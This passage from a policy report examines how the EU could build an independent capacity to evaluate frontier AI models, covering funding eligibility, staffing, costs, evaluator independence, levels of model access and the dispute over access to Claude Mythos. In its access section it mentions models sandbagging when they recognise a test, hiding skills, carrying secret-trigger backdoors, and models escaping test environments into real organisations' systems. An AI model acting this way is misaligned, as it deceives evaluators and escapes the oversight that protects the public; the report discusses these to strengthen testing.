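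The proposed Taskforce might make the capacity easier to build, but it would not replace the capacity, because it would not test models for providers. Portable tests matter most for a consortium or a network, where a test written in Paris has to give the same result in Madrid. The Scientific Panel, together with the AI Office's proposed criteria for evaluators, now covers part of what the Taskforce was meant to do. However, the Panel's members are part-time advisers, and constantly revising technical standards is closer to a full-time job.

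On 16 November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that Europe must strengthen its evaluation infrastructure and expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. In the summary they ask for expertise and infrastructure without choosing a legal form, so the statement supports the aim of the Action Plan but gives little guidance on the design.

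### Who may take part

If most leading evaluators are outside the EU, as the Commission says, it is hard to decide who should be eligible for a call. Limiting it to European organisations would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work, but opening it to everyone might mean paying American or British organisations to do what they already do, leaving Europe as dependent as before.

Whether organisations based in or controlled from non-EU countries can take part probably depends on which funding the Commission uses. The Commission restricts participation in some Digital Europe topics on security grounds, under two provisions of the programme's founding regulation. Article 12(5), which concerns cybersecurity projects, allows it to exclude organisations that are established in the EU but controlled from outside it, as well as organisations in associated countries, which pay into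 the programme to take part. Article 12(6), which covers fields such as AI and supercomputing, lets the same organisations in if they guarantee to protect the EU's security interests. Organisations from countries that are not associated can join only in exceptional cases.

Classifying the capacity as a cybersecurity project or an AI project could determine who may apply, even if the tests were identical. A company in Paris with French owners could take part in either case. A company in Paris with a British owner could be shut out of a cybersecurity call but join an AI call if it gave the required guarantees. METR, an American non-profit that builds software for evaluations, would need an exception.

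Horizon Europe would be more open to British organisations, because Britain has been associated with it since 2024. But Horizon is meant for research, so it would be an odd way to fund routine testing for companies.

Security is a good reason for some restrictions. Evaluators who test models' hacking skills may learn of unfixed software flaws, and those who test for biological risks may hold instructions that should never be released. A foreign government could press an organisation under its control to hand these over. However, a European owner does not make a company's computers secure, and most of the models come from American providers that already work with American and British testers.

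Conditional participation, along the lines of Article 12(6), therefore looks better than a general exclusion. The core team and the confidential material could stay under European control while foreign specialists help to design tests and train staff. The Scientific Panel already includes a limited share of members from outside Europe. Some foreign expertise is also available without a partnership. Paskov and colleagues describe two software platforms for running evaluations, METR's Vivaria and the British institute's Inspect, as a starting point for tests that different organisations can share.

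### How many people the work needs

The AI Office's safety unit, A3, had 37 officials when the enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to tportal. A Commission official gave a count of 38 in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the number at over 40 in a parliamentary reply covered by Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*, and wrote that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Figures for the whole Office range from the "more than 125" on the European Commission's website to the roughly 165 that the trade site Forkast gave in August. These are of little use here because many of the people counted work on research funding, AI in industry or other parts of the Act.

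Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, four times the size of the safety unit. Adding the 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and the 38 extra posts the Commission has requested would bring the unit's total to 110, still 50 short. Even that count is generous, because not all of these people would work on general-purpose models.

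Hiring for the capacity would not close this gap, because its evaluators would not be supervisors. It could also make the gap wider. If the capacity and the AI Office both recruit in 2027, they will compete for the same few people, and a consortium that sets its own salaries may well outbid the Commission. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told reporters that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. Letting staff spend a year or two at the other body and then return might reduce the damage, but only with strict conflict-of-interest rules.

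The British institute started with £100 million, or about €114 million at the exchange rates Transformer used. That is more than twice the €46.5 million for the EU AI Office, according to figures Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The £100 million was starting capital, not a yearly budget, and the institute does a good deal of research besides testing. The sum is therefore better evidence of how much a government was willing to commit at the outset than of what an evaluation body costs.

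### What ten models a year would cost

The following estimate rests on assumptions and is for a body that evaluates ten models a year for all the main systemic risks. It covers a normal year after the body has finished hiring.

Staff are the largest cost. If evaluating each model takes 30 person-months, for example ten people for three months, evaluating ten models a year requires 25 full-time staff. If another 15 people build and repair the tests, and ten handle security, legal work and management, the total is 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. At an average annual cost of €150,000 per person, including the employer's contributions and overheads, they would cost €7.5 million a year.

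Computing would cost €1.4 million a year if the body rented 64 graphics processors around the clock at €2.50 an hour each. It would use them to run simulated networks, operate the other models that help with scoring, and test models whose weights are available for download.

Model usage is what the provider charges for running the model under test. This estimate assumes 20,000 runs per model, where a run is one attempt at one task, at an average of €10 per run. That comes to €200,000 per model, or €2 million a year for ten models.

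Secure premises would cost an assumed €1.5 million a year: €0.6 million for rent and running costs, €0.4 million for building work (€2 million spread over five years), and €0.5 million for guards and monitoring.

The estimate for specialist contractors is the only one based on real prices, and even those are loose comparisons. The British institute received offers of about £64,000 for a review of its risk-assessment methods, according to the government procurement site Find a Tender. For a much larger job, it planned to pay the Canadian research institute Mila £720,000 over about ten months to hire and manage the people who write and produce an expert report (Find a Tender, 2025). At the same exchange rate as before, these amounts are about €73,000 and €820,000. One small contract per model at €75,000 and two large studies a year at €800,000, perhaps an uplift study in biology and one on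 manipulation, would cost €2.35 million in total.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 people at €150,000 | €7.5 million |
| Computing | 64 processors, all year, at €2.50 an hour | €1.4 million |
| Model usage | 10 models × 20,000 runs × €10 | €2.0 million |
| Secure premises | One site for 50 people | €1.5 million |
| Specialist contractors | 10 contracts at €75,000 and 2 at €800,000 | €2.35 million |
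| **Total** | | **€14.75 million** |

The total is about €1.5 million per model. One year would cost more than the AI Office's entire six-lot tender, which suggests that the tender can pay for methods and occasional tests but not for a standing evaluation body.

Doubling staff costs would add €7.5 million, more than doubling any other item would. But pay and headcount are fairly predictable. At an average cost of €110,000 per person the total falls to €12.75 million, and at €200,000 it rises to €17.25 million.

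The price of a test run is much less certain, and varying it across plausible values changes the total most. The total would also fall to €12.75 million if providers gave free access, but it would rise to €22.75 million if the average run cost €50. Such an increase is quite possible. The European Commission cites UK AI Security Institute research which found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has been doubling within months. Longer tasks usually require the model to read and write more text, which raises the bill. The capacity could save money by running fewer attempts, but it would then be more likely to miss something the model can do only occasionally. The call should therefore fund model usage separately, with room to grow, so that evaluators need not choose between paying salaries and running enough tests.

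On these assumptions, €8.25 million of the total is fixed, however many models the body tests. It covers the 25 people who do not evaluate a particular model, the computing, the premises and the two large studies. Each additional model adds €650,000. Five models a year would therefore cost €11.5 million, or €2.3 million each, while twenty would cost €21.25 million, or about €1.1 million each. The fixed costs are another reason to keep the core of the capacity in one place, because five national centres that each tested two models would have to pay many of them five times over.

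With an ordinary Digital Europe grant, the EU would pay about €7.4 million a year and the consortium would have to raise the rest. If it charged providers for the difference, each evaluation would cost the provider almost €740,000. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, but these fees would make up half of the evaluator's income.

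## Judging whether an evaluator is qualified and independent

An evaluator that gets half its income from AI companies has a reason not to upset them. Under the Code of Practice, those companies also choose their external evaluators, so the AI Office has to judge whether the evaluators are competent and independent. Stricter rules apply when the Commission appoints experts for a regulatory evaluation. An organisation could therefore qualify under the Code but not under those rules, which is a problem for a capacity meant to serve both companies and the regulator.

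### When a signatory must bring in outsiders

The Code's duty to use external evaluators, set out in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the full risk assessment that a company completes before it puts a model on the market. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so a company that hires outsiders to test a model's hacking skills has not met it for biological weapons. It does not apply to the lighter, often automated checks that a company runs during training.

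One of the two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as a smaller and cheaper version of a model already on sale. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, or only negligibly higher, on benchmarks of general capability and of the specific risk. The company must know of no other difference, such as in the safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

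This exception will rarely cover a new flagship model, which companies usually release because it scores higher. But a reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if outsiders never tested it. A company may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Appendix 2, which defines these terms, does not clearly prevent a company from using each new model as the reference for the next, so small gains could add up over several releases without an external test.

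The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it can proceed without an external test, but must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. During the Code's final drafting round, the think tank interface had recommended a similar rule that required external assessment by default and allowed an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search. The Code gives the 20 days as an example, not a minimum.

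A company could exploit this exception by offering a low fee and an impossible deadline, then reporting that nobody applied. The planned capacity would make this harder. If a publicly supported evaluator in Europe is known to accept requests, a company that claims to have found no one will have to explain why it did not use that evaluator.

### What counts as qualified

Appendix 3.5 sets three conditions for an "adequately qualified" evaluator. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, as well as technical skill and experience in testing models. It must have suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access.

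The Code is more concrete about evaluation teams in general. The European Commission gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new

A team can combine people with different backgrounds. To assess a biological risk, it might pair a virologist with an engineer who tests models, even if neither has experience in the other's field.

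These qualifications are good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence that an evaluator's tests give the right answer. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Chemical and medical laboratories deal with a related problem through proficiency tests, in which several laboratories analyse the same sample and compare results. The AI Office could similarly give several evaluators the same model and compare their findings. This would cost more than reading CVs, but it would measure the accuracy of their tests more directly.

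None of the three conditions in Appendix 3.5 would exclude an expert, discreet subsidiary of the provider. Independence needs a test of its own.

### The AI Office's proposed scoring system

The scoring system that the AI Office presented at its July 2026 workshop and discussed in its October report covers both skill and independence. The European Commission looks for evaluators who have domain expertise, can run evaluations suited to systemic risks, and are free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

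The Commission's summary does not define these kinds of influence, but a provider would have managerial influence if, for example, one of its executives sat on the evaluator's board. Financial influence could come from fees, shares, donations or free use of models. A provider would have operational influence if it could pick the tasks, stop a test early or edit the report.

Operational influence may be the hardest to detect from outside, because an evaluator also depends on what the provider's employees tell it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with external evaluators. One of these two men said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak to outsiders, which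 OpenAI disputed. An evaluator that is financially independent and has its own board can still learn little if employees are afraid to talk to it.

The workshop participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns, which the Office answered at the workshop and in the written report. The summary does not include the individual objections and replies, or give a scoring scale, weights or a pass mark.

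The report states current views, so it does not bind anyone. A signatory would presumably not break the Code by hiring an evaluator with a low score, but the Office could give the results less weight. The Office also speaks of communicating "parts of" the system, so it may keep some of the scoring private. That would make the system harder to game, but it could also leave evaluators unaware of weaknesses they need to correct.

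The people who gave advice also have an interest in the outcome. The European Commission chose participants for their experience in evaluating models or the quality of their work on AI governance, so some of them will probably be scored under the system they discussed. This is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. Publishing each organisation's comments under its name would at least let others see which ones asked for looser criteria.

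How the Office combines the scores matters as much as the criteria, as two invented evaluators illustrate. A security company in Munich has forty experienced testers but earns 30% of its revenue from guarding the provider's data centres. A university group in Tartu has designed a widely used biology test and charges no fee, but it runs its experiments on free credits from the provider, which must also approve its publications. Both have the expertise, but the company is weak on financial independence, and the group is open to operational influence and has a financial tie through the credits. Without published weights, any numerical score for either would be guesswork.

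The Office should not just add up the points, because the Munich company's skill could then make up for its dependence on the provider. A skilled evaluator with a reason to go easy on a model is also better at making a weak test look thorough. A minimum score for each kind of independence would prevent skill from offsetting dependence. But if both evaluators then failed and nobody else was available, the provider could rely on the Code's exception for unsuccessful searches, and there would be no external test. In that case, the Office could accept a flawed evaluator on conditions, for example that the Tartu group gets the right to publish without approval.

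Formal accreditation would be simpler to plan around. interface recommended that the AI Office set up a clear accreditation scheme for assessors. California has moved in a similar direction. In September 2026 its governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But a yes-or-no decision hides differences between evaluators. An organisation that deserved its accreditation for cyber tests may know nothing about manipulation. Accrediting evaluators separately for each risk would solve most of this problem.

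### Stricter rules for the regulator's own experts

In its invitation to the July workshop, the European Commission expressly excluded the experts it appoints for regulatory evaluations from the proposed scores. According to the Commission, Article 92 requires these experts to meet the criteria of Article 68(2), which also apply to members of the Scientific Panel. They need particular expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

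An evaluator that has never worked for OpenAI but tests every new model for Anthropic can be independent of OpenAI under the Code. But a regulatory evaluation requires independence from any provider, so the evaluator's work for Anthropic also counts against it when the model being evaluated is OpenAI's.

How much ties to a provider count against an expert is less clear. When the European Commission (2025) recruited the Scientific Panel, it required candidates to have no job or contract with any provider when they applied or at any time during their term. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more flexible for experts who carry out evaluations. The Commission must "take into account" shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider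 whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before.

A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator, though even one from two years ago can still matter. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment. The provider can send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission may end an appointment if circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

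| | External evaluator under the Code | Expert appointed under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The provider | The Commission |
| Independent of whom | The provider of the model | Any AI provider |
| Status of the criteria | Voluntary Code and the AI Office's current views | Binding law |
| Recent contracts | Part of financial independence, details still open | The Commission looks back at least 12 months |
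| If the provider objects | It can hire someone else | It can send reasoned objections, and the Commission decides |

The two sets of rules are in tension. Under the Code, an evaluator with access to confidential information must agree to protect it. Such an agreement is normally a contract with the provider, even if the work is unpaid. An organisation that follows the Code therefore develops the kind of relationship that the Commission must consider before appointing it. If the Commission applied the Scientific Panel's outright ban to evaluators, the capacity could probably never carry out a regulatory evaluation while it worked for companies.

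To find experts without such ties, the Commission can publish a call and keep a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use public procurement. None of these guarantees that a suitable team exists. For example, the consultancies in the consortium that will test cyber risks for the AI Office may well have commercial relationships with AI providers, since such firms also sell businesses help with adopting AI. If the Office used them for an evaluation under Article 92, it would have to look at those relationships too.

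### One evaluator with two clients

The hardest case is when an evaluator tests a model for its provider and the AI Office later asks it to evaluate the same model. Suppose the capacity tests an American company's model in March 2028 and concludes that the model gives attackers little help. The company cites the result in its Model Report and releases the model. In September, criminals use the model to break into several hospitals, and the Scientific Panel sends an alert. The Office wants to know whether the company assessed the risk properly, and nobody in the EU knows the model better than the capacity.

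The capacity would be judging its own work. If it now found a serious danger, it would have to explain why it had missed that danger in March. Even honest evaluators might be inclined to blame a new attack technique when in fact they had not tried hard enough.

The capacity would also be investigating a customer. In the earlier estimate, it would charge about €740,000 per evaluation if fees covered half of its costs. A company that submitted two models a year would pay almost €1.5 million, enough to employ ten evaluators. If that company were fined, other providers might take their next models elsewhere.

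Companies could also be more guarded in voluntary tests if they expect that the same evaluator may later test them for the regulator. The AI Office might then gain an expert for one investigation but make a larger number of voluntary tests worse.

If the regulatory evaluation led to a fine, the company could also bring a legal challenge, arguing that the expert had not been independent. Even if its own dealings with the capacity were entirely proper, it could point to the capacity's contracts with competitors.

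### What would reduce the conflict

**Public core funding** would weaken the financial pressure, but the usual Digital Europe grant would cover only half the costs and leave fees to cover the rest. Each time a company stayed away, the capacity would lose €740,000 in fees but save only about €275,000 on model usage and contractors, because it would still have to pay its staff. If the EU paid all fixed costs and salaries and companies paid only that €275,000, losing a customer would not cause a shortfall.

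On the same assumptions, this would cost the EU about €12 million a year instead of €7.4 million. To avoid having taxpayers subsidise tests for some of the world's richest companies, the EU could charge a levy on all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they used the capacity. The EU already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no equivalent, so a levy would need new legislation. Even with public money, evaluators would still depend on companies to give them access for voluntary evaluations.

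Financial auditing gives a rough idea of how much dependence on one customer is too much. Under EU law, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one listed company for three years in a row must tell that company's audit committee and discuss safeguards. In the example, the American company would account for 20% of the capacity's fees. In a statement included in the European Commission's text, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules. An evaluator with equal fees from every customer would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%. In such a small market, an evaluator might be unable to meet a cap on fees from one company, but exceeding 15% could trigger a review by another evaluator.

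**Separate teams** inside the capacity would let one group test models for companies while another worked for the AI Office. In the estimate, 25 people evaluate ten models a year across all the main risks. Dividing them by risk and then by client would leave two or three people per team in some fields, too few to cover for each other. Both groups would also have the same director, who would still worry about the budget. Separation would be more useful for protecting confidential information, because the AI Office's group could be barred from the files of the earlier company test unless the Office obtained them from the provider.

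**Cooling-off periods** bar an evaluator from working for one client for a time after it has worked for another. The Digital Services Act has such a rule for the yearly audits that large platforms must commission and pay for. Auditors may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and may not do so in the 12 months after it. This supports the Commission's decision to have the capacity help with compliance only through evaluations, because an evaluator that also advised on a company's safety rules would later be testing its own advice.

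A cooling-off period works less well between voluntary and regulatory evaluations. If the capacity tested every major provider's models each year, it would never go 12 months without a contract with any of them. Waiting would also make little sense in an emergency, and a year is a long time for a frontier model. The case for a cooling-off period is stronger for individual employees. A rule that nobody may evaluate a former employer's models for, say, two years would reduce the capacity's flexibility somewhat but would not stop its work.

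**Assignment by the regulator** prevents a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. The best evidence comes from a pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how some industrial plants got their environmental auditors. Normally the plants chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the reformed group, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team re-measured some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

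The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would have worked. Re-measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than repeating a three-month test of an AI model. Under the Code, the signatory appoints the evaluator, so the AI Office could not impose one without changing the rules. With only a handful of qualified organisations, random assignment might mean choosing between two. A more modest version would let the capacity decide, without the provider's input, which of its staff test a model and which tests they run.

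**Disclosure of fees** would cost little and could start immediately. The capacity could publish what each company gives it in fees, free credits and other benefits. But people may learn of a conflict and do nothing about it. In 2001, the energy company Enron disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal later that year. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about a different body in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, arguing that naming donors does not amount to managing their influence. Disclosure is most useful when it triggers action, such as the extra review above 15%.

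Evaluators have proposed a less strict standard. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that frontier AI companies not own or govern the evaluators they embed. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The conditions allow ordinary fees, so the capacity could meet them all while earning half its income from the companies whose models it tests.

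## Getting access to models and keeping the tests secure

A company that neither pays the evaluator nor sits on its board can still weaken an external test by handing over a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, withholding its own results, or giving the evaluator only a few days. More access improves the test but also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. The tests themselves can also do harm. In 2026, several models got out of their test environments and into the systems of real organisations.

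Signatories of the Code of Practice must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators get separately.

### What each level of access reveals

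Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into a hospital's network. The least access a company can offer is the public interface that customers use. By sending requests through it, the evaluator learns what an ordinary user could get. But if the model declines to help, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has been trained to refuse. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results for reliable statistics. And an evaluator who has to wait for the public version finds any danger only after customers have the model.

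To measure what a model can do, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards. The company can provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The results then come closer to the model's full ability and indicate what criminals could do if they stole the model or got around its safeguards. Running the same tests with the safeguards on shows how much the safeguards help.

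Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide or shorten this text for customers. An evaluator who can read all of it can see why an attempt failed. The model may not have known how to get past the hospital's login page, or it may have dropped a workable plan halfway. It may also have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, Future of Life Institute, 2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR itself described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Visible reasoning would make sandbagging easier to catch, though the text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

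Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning goes further. The evaluator trains the model on its own examples, as someone who stole the model or a paying customer might. If a few hundred worked examples turn a model that was mediocre at hacking into a good one, the earlier tests underestimated the danger. Such testing matters most for models that customers can download or retrain.

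At this level, which the researchers call grey-box, the company may also reveal the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model gives one dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 10,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. With the probabilities, the evaluator can instead calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. This method suits short, fixed answers, such as the name of a chemical, but helps much less with a hacking task that can succeed in thousands of ways.

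Evaluators can also use internal documents, which can cover the topics in the training data, the standing instructions the model receives, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. An evaluator who knows what the company has already tested can look for gaps instead of repeating the work. Companies vary widely in how much they share. In one case, OpenAI only confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Full reports and transcripts would have let METR judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

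The deepest level, white-box access, covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the signals that pass through it as it works. An evaluator can search these signals for signs that the model is hiding a skill. It can also look for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, which ordinary requests might never contain. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models that anyone can download, and they found no case of an outside evaluator trying it on a closed model. The evaluator might not need a copy of the weights, since the company could run the evaluator's tools on its own servers.

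For a hacking test, a version of the model without safeguards seems the most valuable step up from the public interface, because an evaluator using the public version may measure the model's refusals instead of its skill. Access to the weights matters more for testing whether the model is concealing something. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so an evaluator with the weights and one week could well learn less than one with the version without safeguards and two months.

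### How much access and time the Code requires

Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match each of these standards with an access level. The levels are their interpretation of the Code and are not binding.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
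| Model | Versions with and without safeguards, visible reasoning | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Also the model's internals and custom training methods |
| Information | Training topics, standing instructions, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Also technical settings and the company's evaluation methods | Also full internal reports and the make-up of the training data |
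| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or a release that depends on the result |

They consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies today. That may be right for access to the model itself, because companies have offered fine-tuning and word probabilities before. It is more doubtful for the time evaluators get. The 20 business days come from the Code, which treats them as appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. Some evaluations have therefore fallen short of even the lowest level in the table.

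Even 20 business days would be tight for the planned EU capacity. The earlier cost estimate assumed ten people working for three months on each model, and 20 business days cover only one of those months. The team would have to build its tests on older models in the first month, run them in the second and write up the results in the third. This schedule would work only if the company announced its plans early and sent its documents before giving access to the model.

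The company may also keep changing the model during those weeks, so the version that reaches the market can differ from the one the evaluators tested. The capacity's contracts should therefore name the exact version being tested and include a right to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Access by agreement or by order

Evaluators usually get access to a model before release by agreement with the provider. A contract can set the level of access, the dates and how secrets are handled, and neither side has to prove that the law applies. But the provider can refuse, offer less access than the evaluator wants, or change its mind for the next model.

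The other route is for the Commission to order access under Article 92(3) of the AI Act. The order must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for not complying. Before the order is issued, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The capacity could not issue an order, and would gain access through one only if the Commission appointed it as an independent expert for that evaluation.

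The Act mentions interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code, which leaves a lot open to dispute. The Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation. It published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments for four weeks and adopted the final version on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

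The final version lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the provider must remove any technical or other limits that would seriously impede the work.

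The Commission can also request every level of access that the provider's employees have. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to this provision in the draft as "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The objection has some force, because if employee access were the limit, a company that gave few people access to its weights could face a lighter inspection than a more careless one. In the final version, employee access is only one example of what the Commission may request, so strict internal rules do not protect a provider from broader requests. The association also wanted a way to contest the terms before complying, but the final article on access does not include one.

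The Future of Life Institute supported the broad powers but wanted the regulation to cover model versions both with and without safeguards. The final article does not mention versions without safeguards, though the Commission could probably obtain one if the company's employees already use it. If no such version exists, a provider might argue that it does not have to build one. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts could try to remove the safeguards themselves, but this would take some of their time.

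Uuk also asked for extendable evaluation periods that match the complexity and risk of the model. The Commission has to set a deadline for the provider to grant access, but the regulation has no minimum duration for that access. The Commission can presumably specify the duration in each decision, and it would be wise to do so, because a provider could otherwise grant access by the deadline and withdraw it a week later.

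The Commission's most unusual power is to require a provider to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do. The draft wording was "disable and remove", but the final version has only "disable". Uuk welcomed the rule because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. An evaluator that works by agreement with the provider has to negotiate this protection if it wants to keep its test questions private.

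### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute tested it, while the Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer but could not yet say who in the EU would get access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, he avoided the question.

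The Commission could not compel anyone to grant access before 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. Regnier said it would ensure access to Mythos after that date "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Before that date, Anthropic offered to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The offer followed a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

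The EU was not ready to accept Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos immediately because it first had to set up a framework for secure access, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US government then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. The Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

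In September ENISA began testing a newer version, Mythos 5. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had received Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but access to Mythos had taken five months from the first announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

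ENISA's access was only a partial success. Anthropic had already produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The UK institute did not get it either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, so an evaluator that had early access to one model cannot count on it for the next. No one has announced which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. If the safeguards are on, a reassuring result could mean little more than that the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

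The Commission's account suggests that the tests were arranged voluntarily. The Next Web presents them as an early application of Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties, while the power to evaluate models is in Article 92. No order for access under Article 92(3) had become public by December 2026.

The new power would have solved only part of the problem. A company that faces an American ban and a European order may be unable to obey both. It could also argue that a model it shares only with selected partners is not yet on the EU market, and so is outside the Commission's authority. The safest approach for the capacity would be to sign standing agreements with the main providers before any model becomes controversial. Such an agreement could fix the notice period, the access level and the exact configuration, and require the company to give reasons if it withholds a model.

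### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation gives evaluators long-term, employee-like access, which could avoid a new negotiation for every model. The European Commission cites as examples a white paper by the research organisation GovAI, principles by the evaluator Apollo Research, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on minimum conditions for embedding evaluators.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to trying embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute only days earlier. Hungary's proposal goes further and would place EU safety teams inside the labs. Who employs the evaluators matters a good deal, because a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators it has chosen to let in.

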